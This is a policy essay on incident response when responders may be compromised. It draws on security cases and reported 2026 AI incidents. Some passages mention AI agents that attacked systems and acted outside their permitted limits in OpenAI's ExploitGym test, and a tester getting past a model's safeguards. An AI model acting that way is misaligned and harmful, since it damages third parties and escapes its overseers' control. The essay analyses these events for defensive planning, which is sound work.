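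Several witnesses will sometimes contradict each other, and responders may lose time deciding whom to believe. This does less harm if many parties can report but only a few can give orders. Contradictions can also show responders what to check, as when the outside investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked.

Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence if they have read each other's drafts. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their work, so the two reports aren't fully independent confirmation where they agree. Each witness could write down its account and give the others a hash of it before they compare notes. Anyone could then check that no witness had changed its account to match the others.

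The objection about spies is harder to answer, since every extra channel that holds the full facts can leak them. But most channels don't need the full facts. A website owner can report strange traffic without knowing anything about the lab, and a whistleblower office can start with a short summary.

Inside investigators are the exception, because they need to see nearly everything. Working on OpenAI's premises kept the raw transcripts off METR's own computers, where a spy might have found them, but it also made the investigators less independent, because they had to rely on OpenAI's systems. They could reduce that reliance by taking away only a hash of every file they read, so that they could later show whether anyone had changed the originals.

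## How often responders are compromised, and whether it can be known in time

The four views differ first over how far responders can trust one another. If responders are rarely compromised, or their colleagues would notice quickly, giving everything to one authority or small circle is reasonable. If compromise is common and stays hidden, early warnings and independent channels look better. Nobody has measured how common compromise is, and the best-documented cases come from ordinary computer security.

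| Case | What it exposed | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2020 | Email of the acting secretary and of threat hunters | Months | A private security company |
| Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, 2021–2025 | Victims' response chats and calls | Not reported | Victims, sometimes because the intruder showed itself |
| CISA, 2024 | Data on chemical plants and other infrastructure | Up to three days | A researcher and a supplier |
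| Ransomware negotiator, from 2023 | Clients' bargaining positions | Not reported; the first charges came in 2025 | Investigators |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | The means to impersonate websites | 32 days, then 40 more before the public knew | A routine check, then a Gmail user in Iran |
| xz, 2024 | A component of many Linux systems | About five weeks | A developer puzzled by slow logins |

### Intruders in the responders' mail and calls

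In December 2020 US officials learned that hackers, probably Russian, had spent months inside at least nine federal agencies, largely through network software from SolarWinds. One was the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA. *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* (Suderman, 2021) reports that the intruders reached the accounts of the acting secretary, Chad Wolf, and of staff whose jobs included hunting foreign hackers. *SolarWinds cyberhack gained access to then-acting DHS chief's emails* (Levine and Barr, 2021) reports that dozens of officials were affected, possibly including the heads of CISA. The department mentioned only "a small number" of accounts. Both news reports rely on anonymous officials, and nobody has said publicly what the intruders learned.

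CISA's detection system, Einstein, had missed the intrusion. In the days after its discovery, Wolf and other senior officials switched to newly wiped phones and the encrypted app Signal. Other parts of the government were slower, and the Federal Aviation Administration struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran the SolarWinds software. The case counts against relying on one government authority, because the people who would have received a report were among the victims. It also supports having a detector that the government doesn't run.

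Criminals with far fewer resources have got into response channels too. Lapsus$ was a loose extortion group whose members included teenagers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes the group joining and monitoring a victim's response channels. On one occasion, it took over a shared screen and deleted the victim's resources while the victim watched. Some victims moved to out-of-band channels, which the board found was common among the organisations that coped best. Lapsus$ also obtained customer data by posing as police and sending companies fake emergency requests. Someone could impersonate the authority in the same way when calling a lab during an incident.

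FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory updated in July 2025, describes a second group that searches its victims' Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion. Its members "frequently" join calls about the response, probably to learn how the defenders are hunting them. They sometimes create an account for an invented employee and support it with fake social media profiles.

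These cases mostly support limiting the response to a small, vetted group. Someone posing as an invented colleague can listen unnoticed for an hour on a call of sixty people, but would stand out on a call with eight people who have met each other.

### The 2024 breach of CISA

On 19 January 2024 CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products, which CISA also used. It had applied Ivanti's recommended protections on 11 January and was running Ivanti's integrity checker every day, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, but an intruder got past both.

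The intruder reached two systems. The CISA Gateway contained assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Chemical Security Assessment Tool contained security plans for chemical plants and personal details of 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for screening against terrorist watch lists. In a reply attached to Grassley (2025), a senator's letter demanding answers from the agency, CISA's director acknowledges that the warnings came from a security researcher and a CISA vendor, on 25 and 26 January. CISA then immediately cut off the chemical system.

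CISA (2024) wrote in its June letter to the people affected that it had found no evidence that anyone took their data. DHS had told Congress in April, in a notice also attached to Grassley's letter, that CISA had such a limited view of activity on the old system that it "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Both statements can be true, but people who read only the June letter would have felt safer than they should have.

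Telling people also took much longer than finding the intruder. DHS decided on 25 March that the intrusion was a major incident and notified Congress four days later. The letters to individuals are dated 20 June, nearly five months after the discovery.

Like the Gateway, a national reporting authority for AI would hold a collection of other organisations' weaknesses. CISA knew about the danger and had taken the recommended steps, but it still needed outsiders to tell it that an intruder was inside. This is a serious problem for supporters of a single hub, though they can fairly reply that CISA had encrypted the personal data and isolated the system quickly once it knew.

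### Responders who worked for the attackers

Angelo Martino worked for a firm that specialises in negotiating with criminals who have locked a company's files and want a ransom. From April 2023, a ransomware group called BlackCat paid him to reveal how much the firm's clients were willing to pay and how they planned to negotiate, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He gave BlackCat this information about five clients.

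Martino also attacked other companies with Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, using BlackCat's software. They extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. BlackCat took 20% of any ransom and the three split the rest, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martin and Goldberg were each sentenced to four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino to 70 months in July. The government has seized $10 million of Martino's assets, and the court scheduled a hearing for 17 September on repaying the victims.

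Martino was clearly captured, since he was working for the other side for money, and he would have been on any out-of-band channel the five clients set up. Hiring a second firm to check the first might not have worked either, because the conspirators worked at two different response firms. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* names Martin's employer as DigitalMint and Goldberg's as Sygnia. Prosecutors charged the men but not the firms.

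This weakens the case for a small circle, whose members would probably all have passed a background check. It supports using independent channels, but only if someone chooses the second channel because its interests are separate, not just its name.

### DigiNotar's silence

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital files a browser uses to check that a site such as Google is genuine. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on 19 July, cancelled the ones it knew about and hired a security firm. But it kept the breach secret, as described in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. By the end of July, the company believed it had contained the intrusion.

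DigiNotar had not revoked a fraudulent Google certificate. From 4 August, someone used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. A Gmail user there received a browser warning and asked about it on a public forum. The certificate was public by 28 August, and the Dutch government learned of the breach the next day.

*Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight of the servers that managed certificates at DigiNotar. The company generally kept its logs on those servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries were therefore some evidence of what the intruder had done, but their absence did not show that the intruder had done nothing. On 3 September DigiNotar's board appointed a director to act on behalf of the Dutch state, and the company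 no longer controlled the response.

The case for early public warning is strongest here, because DigiNotar was both compromised and captured, and nobody could have listed the victims in advance. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, DigiNotar found evidence on 28 July that computers in Iran were checking the false certificates. A public warning that day would have come a week before the interception began. The interim report also dates the cancellation of the Google certificate to 29 July, but according to the final report it was still in force a month later. A legal duty to tell the government might have worked as well, if DigiNotar had obeyed it. Only a government could have put its own director in charge of the company.

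### Going around a suspect maintainer

In early 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux system, were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone with permission to change the project's code had added it after more than two years of helpful work under the name Jia Tan.

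Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainers of xz would normally have heard first. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that he didn't report the problem to them because someone in the project seemed to be involved. An intruder might have hijacked that person's account, but its owner had discussed "fixes" for errors that the backdoor caused, which made a hijacking less likely. Freund had already sent Debian a preliminary report, thinking the problem was Debian's own. He then told a private mailing list for companies and groups that distribute Linux, and one of them told CISA.

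The list's members kept the news secret for one more day. Their moderator, who writes as Solar Designer (2024), later explained that distributors needed time to prepare safe versions, other coordinators were also at work, and nobody knew how the culprit would react to learning how much the community had found out. When Freund published on 29 March, many users could simply install an update.

This helps the small circle, as long as the circle can leave out the member who would normally come first. But detection depended on luck. Freund was not a security researcher, and if the backdoor had run a little faster, he would have had no reason to look.

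### Breaches at AI labs and agencies

The best-documented compromise at an AI lab is still the one that OpenAI's own agents carried out at the company in July 2026. Less public information is available about compromises by human intruders.

In early 2023 someone got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The company told its employees that April, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website, including customers' names and email addresses but no passwords or chats. Mixpanel discovered the attack by 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach within a couple of days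 and stopped using Mixpanel.

Responders can also expose information without an intruder. In January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, setting off CISA's automatic alerts. The agency said that he had permission and that his use was brief and limited. The documents weren't classified. But if an official uploaded an incident report about OpenAI in the same way, OpenAI would receive it.

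No outside adversary followed a lab's incident response as it happened in any of these cases. That could mean such spying is rare, or that labs haven't noticed it. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked systems for sharing information about threats and incidents as the second most important AI security priority. Vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities is on the same agenda, but outside the ten most important items. Building the sharing system first seems risky if unvetted staff would receive the reports.

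### The search for Aldrich Ames

In 1985 the CIA began losing its agents in the Soviet Union. Within about a year the Soviet authorities had arrested most of them, and they executed at least ten. Aldrich Ames, an officer in the division that ran these agents, had sold their names. At first the CIA couldn't tell whether the cause was a traitor, a bugged office or a broken code.

CIA officers sent test messages about invented recruitments over channels they suspected, then watched for a Soviet reaction. None came, which made intercepted communications a less likely source of the leak. The CIA also limited knowledge of new cases to a very small group, and the agents in those cases survived. This suggested that the source of the leak had access to the older cases but not the new ones.

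Investigators later listed 198 employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 for closer study, including Ames. The decisive clue came in 1992, when Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, checked the dates of Ames's bank deposits against those of his approved meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Ames had met the diplomat on 17 May 1985 and deposited $9,000 the next day, and later meetings fitted the same pattern. By the time the FBI arrested him in February 1994, he had been spying for almost nine years and had passed two lie detector tests.

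Comparing access lists works best when one person is responsible for every leak. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, betrayed some of the same people as Ames, and the FBI didn't catch him until 2001. While looking for that second spy, it spent years pursuing Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer.

An incident response group can make the same comparison much faster if it has recorded who received what. In the stolen-weights case, only two people knew the eviction date until shortly beforehand. If the intruder had fled just before that date, the list of suspects would have been very short. But the comparison starts only after the adversary has used the information, so the harm may already have happened.

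### One leaker among eight

Responders can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of a message, so that if one leaks, they can tell whose it was. For eight recipients, they need eight versions, which they can make by varying three details with two possible values each (2³ = 8).

| Recipient | Ticket number ends in | Decoy server | Test account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Oak | Kim |
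| B | 3 | Oak | Lee |
| C | 3 | Elm | Kim |
| D | 3 | Elm | Lee |
| E | 7 | Oak | Kim |
| F | 7 | Oak | Lee |
| G | 7 | Elm | Kim |
| H | 7 | Elm | Lee |

If the leaked copy has 7, Oak and Lee, it came from F. The details must not cause an honest recipient to make a mistake. They should also be facts rather than choices of wording, because an AI system could reword the message in seconds and erase any marks of that kind.

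Two leakers who compare their copies can defeat this. Suppose B and C are working together. Their copies differ on the server and the account, so they combine C's server with B's account and leak a message with 3, Elm and Lee. That is D's version, so the responders accuse an innocent colleague. A and H differ on every detail, so they could frame any of the others. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 can produce somebody else's version. Any pair can also leave out the details that differ, and then the leak does not identify any one person.

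Responders can protect the innocent by using eight details and changing a different one in each copy. Two leakers still can't tell which value is the unusual one where their copies differ, and they can't imitate a mark that neither has seen. If they choose at random between the two values for each of those details, they have a 75% chance of exposing at least one of themselves, but they can still leave both details out. In 1995 the computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw proved that, with three or more recipients, no marking scheme can be certain of catching leakers who combine their copies. Schemes with a small chance of error exist, but they can need thousands of marks, which might fit in a large data file but not in a memo.

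If an intruder publishes nothing, responders have to watch what it does. For example, they can tell four of the eight about a decoy server and see whether anyone touches it. If someone does, the responders repeat the test with two of those four, and then with one of those two, so three rounds are enough. A round with no reaction is weak evidence, though. If there is exactly one leaker and the intruder takes the bait 70% of the time when it hears of it, there is still a 23% chance after such a round that the leaker is among the four who were told (0.15 ÷ 0.65).

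Each round of testing might take a day, which is too slow for an intrusion as short as the one at Hugging Face. Even a clear result may point only to a stolen account, as in the stolen-weights case. These tests suit a long investigation better than the first hours of an incident, when responders have to choose their channels without knowing who is leaking.

### Giving the case to Kim Philby

All these tests depend on the loyalty of the person running them. In the late summer of 1945, Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer posted as vice-consul in Istanbul, offered to sell the British the names of Soviet agents in London. He said that one of them headed a counterintelligence section. Volkov believed that Moscow could read some British ciphers, so he insisted that nobody telegraph his offer, and the British sent it to London by diplomatic bag, which was slower.

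In London, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) gave the case to Kim Philby, who ran the section that worked against Soviet espionage. His job made him the natural choice, but he was a Soviet agent. He warned his Soviet contact and delayed his trip to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, Soviet officers had flown Volkov back to Moscow, where he was later executed. MI6 forced Philby out in 1951 after other evidence cast suspicion on him, and he fled to Moscow in 1963.

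Volkov chose a secure channel, but his warning went to a compromised specialist. This is the worst case for relying on a single authority or a small circle, because the same trusted person received the warning, controlled the response and could explain the delay. A second office with its own copy of the warning might have asked why it was taking so long to reach Volkov.

His offer also contained a clue about whom to avoid, so no head of a counterintelligence section should have handled it until someone else had looked into the accusation. Freund followed a similar rule in 2024 when he withheld his report from the maintainers of xz. An AI lab's incident plan could require that any report that might concern its usual recipient go to someone else, who would also look for the leaker.

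### Why these cases give no base rate

The six cases here are only the compromises that somebody discovered. If half of all compromises are discovered, the total is about twelve, but if only one in twenty is, the total is about 120. Calculating a rate would also require the number of responses in which nobody was compromised, and nobody keeps that count. These cases therefore don't support setting a recipient's risk at 1%, 10% or any other figure.

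The known cases are probably unusual as well. Lapsus$ liked attention, and at least once attackers lost their access because they boasted about it publicly. A quieter group reading the same chats might never have appeared in a report. Some organisations that Lapsus$ attacked declined to take part in the Cyber Safety Review Board's review. The Scattered Spider advisory uses the word "frequently" about only one group and gives no number of calls.

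Outsiders raised the alarm at DHS and CISA, and an outsider exposed DigiNotar. But an organisation that finds an intruder itself can often deal with it quietly, so the case never becomes public. The known cases may therefore understate how often organisations catch their own intruders and make independent channels look more useful than they are.

Auditing a random sample of closed responses, including those in which nobody suspected anything, would help estimate how often responders are compromised. Suppose auditors examined 100 responses and found no compromised member. If they never missed a compromise, the true share of responses with a compromised member would probably be below about 3%, because at 3% there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. If they could detect only half of all compromises, the limit would rise to about 6%. Labs and agencies would have to let outsiders read their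 response logs and check their devices, including those of the people who ran the response.

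## Whether leaks or delays do more harm

Nobody has measured how often responders are compromised, but a lab in the middle of an incident still has to decide how many people to tell. Telling more people can shorten the incident but makes a leak more likely. A small model illustrates this tradeoff, though every number in it is invented.

### A model of circle size

Suppose each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of being compromised. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, that is about 10% for 5 recipients and 64% for 50. Suppose also that containment takes 20/n days, so that one person would need 20 days and ten people would need two. The incident does *h* units of harm a day until then, and a leak costs 30 units. The expected loss is:

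20h/n + 30 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Expected loss, slow incident (h = 1) | Expected loss, fast incident (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8.4 | 68.4 |
| 6 | 11% | **6.8** | 36.8 |
| 12 | 22% | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| 23 | 37% | 12.0 | **19.8** |
| 50 | 64% | 19.5 | 23.1 |

The best circle has 6 people in the slow incident and 23 in the fast one. In the fast incident, any size from 18 to 30 comes within half a unit of the best result, so the exact number matters little. Judging the speed correctly matters much more. A circle of 6 in a fast incident is 17 units worse than the best choice, while a circle of 23 in a slow incident is only about 5 units worse. On these numbers, responders who can't tell how fast the harm is growing should lean towards telling more people.

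If *h* is above about 27, telling everyone is at least as good as any closed circle, because even a guaranteed leak does only 30 units of harm. But this result assumes that every extra person helps, which is probably the least realistic part of the model.

### What breaks the model

The risks are not independent. Suppose all the recipients use one mail server, and there is a 20% chance that the intruder can read it. In the slow incident, the lowest achievable loss rises from 6.8 units to 12.0, and the best circle grows from six people to seven. Dropping people from the list barely reduces this risk, but moving to an out-of-band channel would remove it.

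People also differ in how useful they are, so it is better to consider recipients one at a time. In July 2026, another OpenAI engineer might have added little, while one person at Hugging Face could say which credentials the attacker had taken. A person with a 2% chance of being compromised adds at most 0.6 units of expected harm from a leak (2% of 30). That person is worth telling if they bring containment forward by more than about 14 hours in the slow incident, or an hour and a half in the fast one. Someone who would only need briefing and ask questions is not worth telling, however fast the incident moves.

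Finally, the adversary may already know what a leak would reveal. If there is a 70% chance that it does, a leak causes 9 units of harm on average instead of 30, and the best circle size in the slow incident doubles to 12.

The model also treats the harm from a leak as known. Real leaks have varied widely in how much harm they did, and investigators often can't establish whether there was one.

### Leaks from Microsoft's partner programme

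The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can protect their customers sooner. It is a large, vetted group whose members sign non-disclosure agreements.

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in the Windows remote-control feature. Two days later, code that could crash machines without the fix was public. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledges that the code appeared to match details the company had given its partners. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) said that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its agreement, and announced its removal from the partner programme.

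Here a vetted member clearly broke the rules, but the damage was probably modest. The fix was already out when the code appeared, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine. The same leak a month earlier could have done far more harm.

The 2025 case did more damage, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. Attackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing documents. According to ProPublica, Microsoft found that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint's flaws by 7 July, one day before the company released a fix. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said that MAPP partners had received details of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that this timing made several experts suspect a leak from the programme. Microsoft investigated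 but has not publicly named a partner as the source, and the hackers might have found the flaws themselves.

Even if a partner did leak, that doesn't explain all the harm. The hackers got around the 8 July fix, and Microsoft did not start releasing a stronger one until about 20 July. A better first fix would have protected customers whether or not anyone had leaked.

Microsoft then restricted early access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government (Claims Journal, 2025). China has had such a rule since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. A partner there could keep its systems secure and still have to give its government the details, so a non-disclosure agreement is not much help. According to Windows Central, the affected partners now receive a general written description when the fix comes out, instead of code that demonstrates the flaw. This seems better than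 expelling them, because they can still protect their customers but have much less to leak.

### The early end of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo

An embargo can also fail without a spy or a broken promise. On 1 June 2017, Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down. In late December, an AMD engineer strongly hinted at the reason in a message to the Linux mailing list. The Register published a story on 2 January, and the companies announced the flaws the next day, six days early.

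The embargo had lasted seven months. No attack using the flaws in those six days has come to light, but the early announcement did force companies to publish before some fixes were ready. The bigger problem was that the embargo had excluded even CERT/CC, which learned of the flaws only when the public did. It first advised replacing the processor, which was impractical for almost everyone, but soon advised installing updates instead. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government in advance because nobody seemed to be exploiting the flaws.

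Three research teams found Meltdown independently. An adversary may find a flaw like that too, so keeping it secret probably protects less each month, even if nobody in the circle leaks it.

### The Kaseya key

On 2 July 2021 a criminal group called REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, whose software lets IT firms manage other companies' computers remotely. The attack locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, closed about 800 shops because its tills stopped working. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock all the victims' files.

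That September, The Washington Post reported that the FBI had obtained the key from REvil's servers and held it for almost three weeks. The FBI was planning an operation against the group, and releasing the key could have revealed that agents had access to its systems. Other agencies had agreed to wait, partly because the harm looked less severe than they had first feared. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that such decisions were complex and that agencies made them jointly. He also said that it takes time to test and validate a key before giving it to victims.

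The need to test the key was the weaker reason for the delay, since a security company that Kaseya hired turned the key into a working tool within a day. The planned operation was a serious reason, because stopping REvil could have protected future victims, and US agencies and their partners did disrupt the group that autumn. But REvil went offline on its own on 13 July, before the FBI could act, and Kaseya did not receive the key until 21 July. For those last eight days, the FBI was protecting an operation against servers that had disappeared. Keeping the FBI's access secret still had some value, because REvil might have come back, and in September it did. But the FBI could share the key without revealing that access. When Kaseya announced that it had the key, it said only that a third party had supplied it.

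The delay caused the loss of at most about 28,500 business-days, assuming all 1,500 businesses were unable to work for 19 days. The true figure must be much lower, because many businesses restored their files from backups and had little use for the key by the time it arrived.

In these cases, delays left identified victims waiting for help that somebody already had, and no leak has a comparable record of identified victims. That doesn't prove that delay is usually worse, because victims can complain about a delay once they learn of it, while a company attacked as a result of a leak may never find out why.

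### Attacks before and after disclosure

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured what happens when a flaw becomes public. They had records from Symantec's security software showing which files 11 million computers had received and when. They checked whether any files later identified as attacks had arrived before the flaws they used were public. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before they were public, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early.

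The data on these flaws support both sides of the argument. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, which shows that silence does not protect people from an adversary who already has the flaw. But the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, so publication can turn a few careful attacks into a great many.

Most attacks before disclosure reached few computers, so a flaw can do more total harm in the weeks after publication than in the months before. But the study covers only 18 flaws, from a period that ended more than a decade ago, and it misses attacks that security software never identified. The 100,000-fold increase is also the largest in the study.

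Attackers have since become much faster. The security firm Mandiant reported that the average time between a fix and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that about 32% of those it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they became public. Both firms sell this sort of information and can count only attacks that somebody noticed, but the direction of change is hard to dispute. AI systems that can work out what a fix repairs have probably shortened the time further.

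A coordinator can therefore no longer assume that users have weeks to install a fix. It should get the fix to as many users as possible on the day it publishes, and prepare large operators beforehand. Once attacks have started, waiting for a perfect fix makes less sense than it did in 2012.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed a discovery affecting encryption algorithms in current use. He described it as new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the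 US National Security Agency.

NSA had issued its own warning the day before, urging the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, it also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Both statements can be true if an attack is possible but very expensive, but a reader without a background in cryptography would have had trouble working that out.

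In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies describe their reporting as prompt, but they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't check this.

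Officials had strong reasons for keeping the details secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Nobody can replace the encryption on every bank server, phone and car in a few weeks, so a published method could help attackers for years.

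#### How the secret came out

VandeHei reports that the administration and the labs had been discussing the matter since the summer, and that the secret held for months. Details then came out quickly. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, a blogger's timeline of the week, shows that the report also listed the areas of mathematics concerned, so the leak of an instruction meant to contain the danger showed the public where to look. By 5 December, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was describing about two weeks of increasingly detailed rumours. Some of the rumours had no real source, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk came from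 people misreading a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

NSA's official guidance gave away more by telling operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) pointed out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the guidance ruled out the most common elliptic curves, which are used to agree on keys and sign messages. It still accepted larger curves and an older method, RSA, as temporary substitutes. Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred that the common 256-bit curves were probably much weaker than people had thought.

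Matishak and Martin point out two facts that count against this inference. The guidance does not describe those curves as weakened, and the curves are not approved for US national security systems anyway. But the episode resembles the Linux changes of 2017. Useful advice has to name what to replace, and any expert who reads the list can guess why it needs replacing.

#### What the vagueness cost

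Other people's guesses differed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) records that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. A firm that followed the Cloudflare advice might have spent money replacing RSA keys that NSA still accepted for the time being.

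The deadlines also differed. Britain kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their move forward to the first half of 2027. The two labs know what they found, so their schedule may be the best public evidence of how urgent they think the problem is. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

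Soghoian worries most that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which can take important systems down. He wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them speak, because as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. This would help if the experts could settle practical questions, such as whether RSA is safe as a stopgap, without describing the attack. That might be difficult, given how much Valsorda inferred from a list of algorithms.

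Waiting also did harm before December. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If the affected algorithms protected a message sent in September, an upgrade in December can't protect copies already stored. Officials could have pressed harder for upgrades in the summer without mentioning a discovery, since the replacement methods already existed. But that might not have worked very well, because people seem to move faster when they have a reason. Trump's executive order of June had already set deadlines for federal agencies, and Whitehouse admitted that some people thought of the British deadlines as optional.

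#### An interested party in charge of the secret

The NSA has a conflict of interest in deciding when to warn the public about a weakness in common encryption. It protects American communications but also breaks into other people's, so the weakness could be valuable to it. Its role may grow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research into cryptography at its request, and it is considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at significant findings, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post and based on anonymous sources.

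VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. This is some evidence that the agency did not hold back the discovery for its own use. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew of the weaknesses before the labs found them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

A pause won't keep the weaknesses hidden forever. Two companies found them separately within months, and AI labs in other countries could find them too. A pause may help, but only if people use the time to upgrade.

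### Which features favour secrecy and which favour speed

| Feature of the incident | Favours secrecy | Favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while responders wait | Slow, or not yet started | Growing by the hour |
| What the adversary knows | Neither the flaw nor that anyone has noticed | It is using the flaw or reading the responders' messages |
| Who can reduce the harm | A few known organisations | Many people, including victims nobody has identified |
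| Remedy | Not ready | Ready, and safe to use |
| Damage from a leak | Lasting and widespread | Small, or over once the fix is out |

Delay usually does more harm than a leak when an agent is attacking another company's servers, so the agent's developer should call the victim within minutes and deal with the rest of the contact list afterwards. If a lab discovers in testing that its model can break widely used software, a leak is usually the greater danger, and the lab should tell the software's maker and few others until a fix exists.

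In harder cases, both leaks and delays do harm. In the cryptography case, publishing the method could do damage for years, but millions of people needed to install a remedy that already existed. Officials were right to give the advice and keep the method secret, but they should also have answered the question about RSA plainly. In the Kaseya case, REvil didn't know that the FBI was inside its servers, which was a reason for secrecy, but that reason deserved less weight each day that businesses stayed shut.

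Responders can usually see whether people are being harmed and whether a remedy works, but they can only guess what the adversary knows or whether a colleague will leak. When what they can see clearly favours speed, only strong evidence about the adversary or a likely leak would justify waiting. If responders do wait, they should write down the reason and check every day whether it still applies.

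## Who may order a shutdown when the chain of command is in doubt

The AI system may still be running while responders decide whether to keep waiting, so somebody needs the authority to stop it before the facts are settled. This is hard to arrange when the person who normally gives the order may be compromised or captured, or when an intruder may have forged the order.

### Stopping too late and stopping on a bad order

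At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

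*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable for 18 days. CEPA, a Washington research institute, thinks the order hurt defenders who had been using the models against cyberattacks. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been able to fix the flaw.

On 27 June, while the order was still in force, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue.

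Within one month, the government stopped two models on disputed evidence, and a lab failed to stop agents that were already acting outside their permitted limits. If Anthropic's account is right, the government's decision was also an error.

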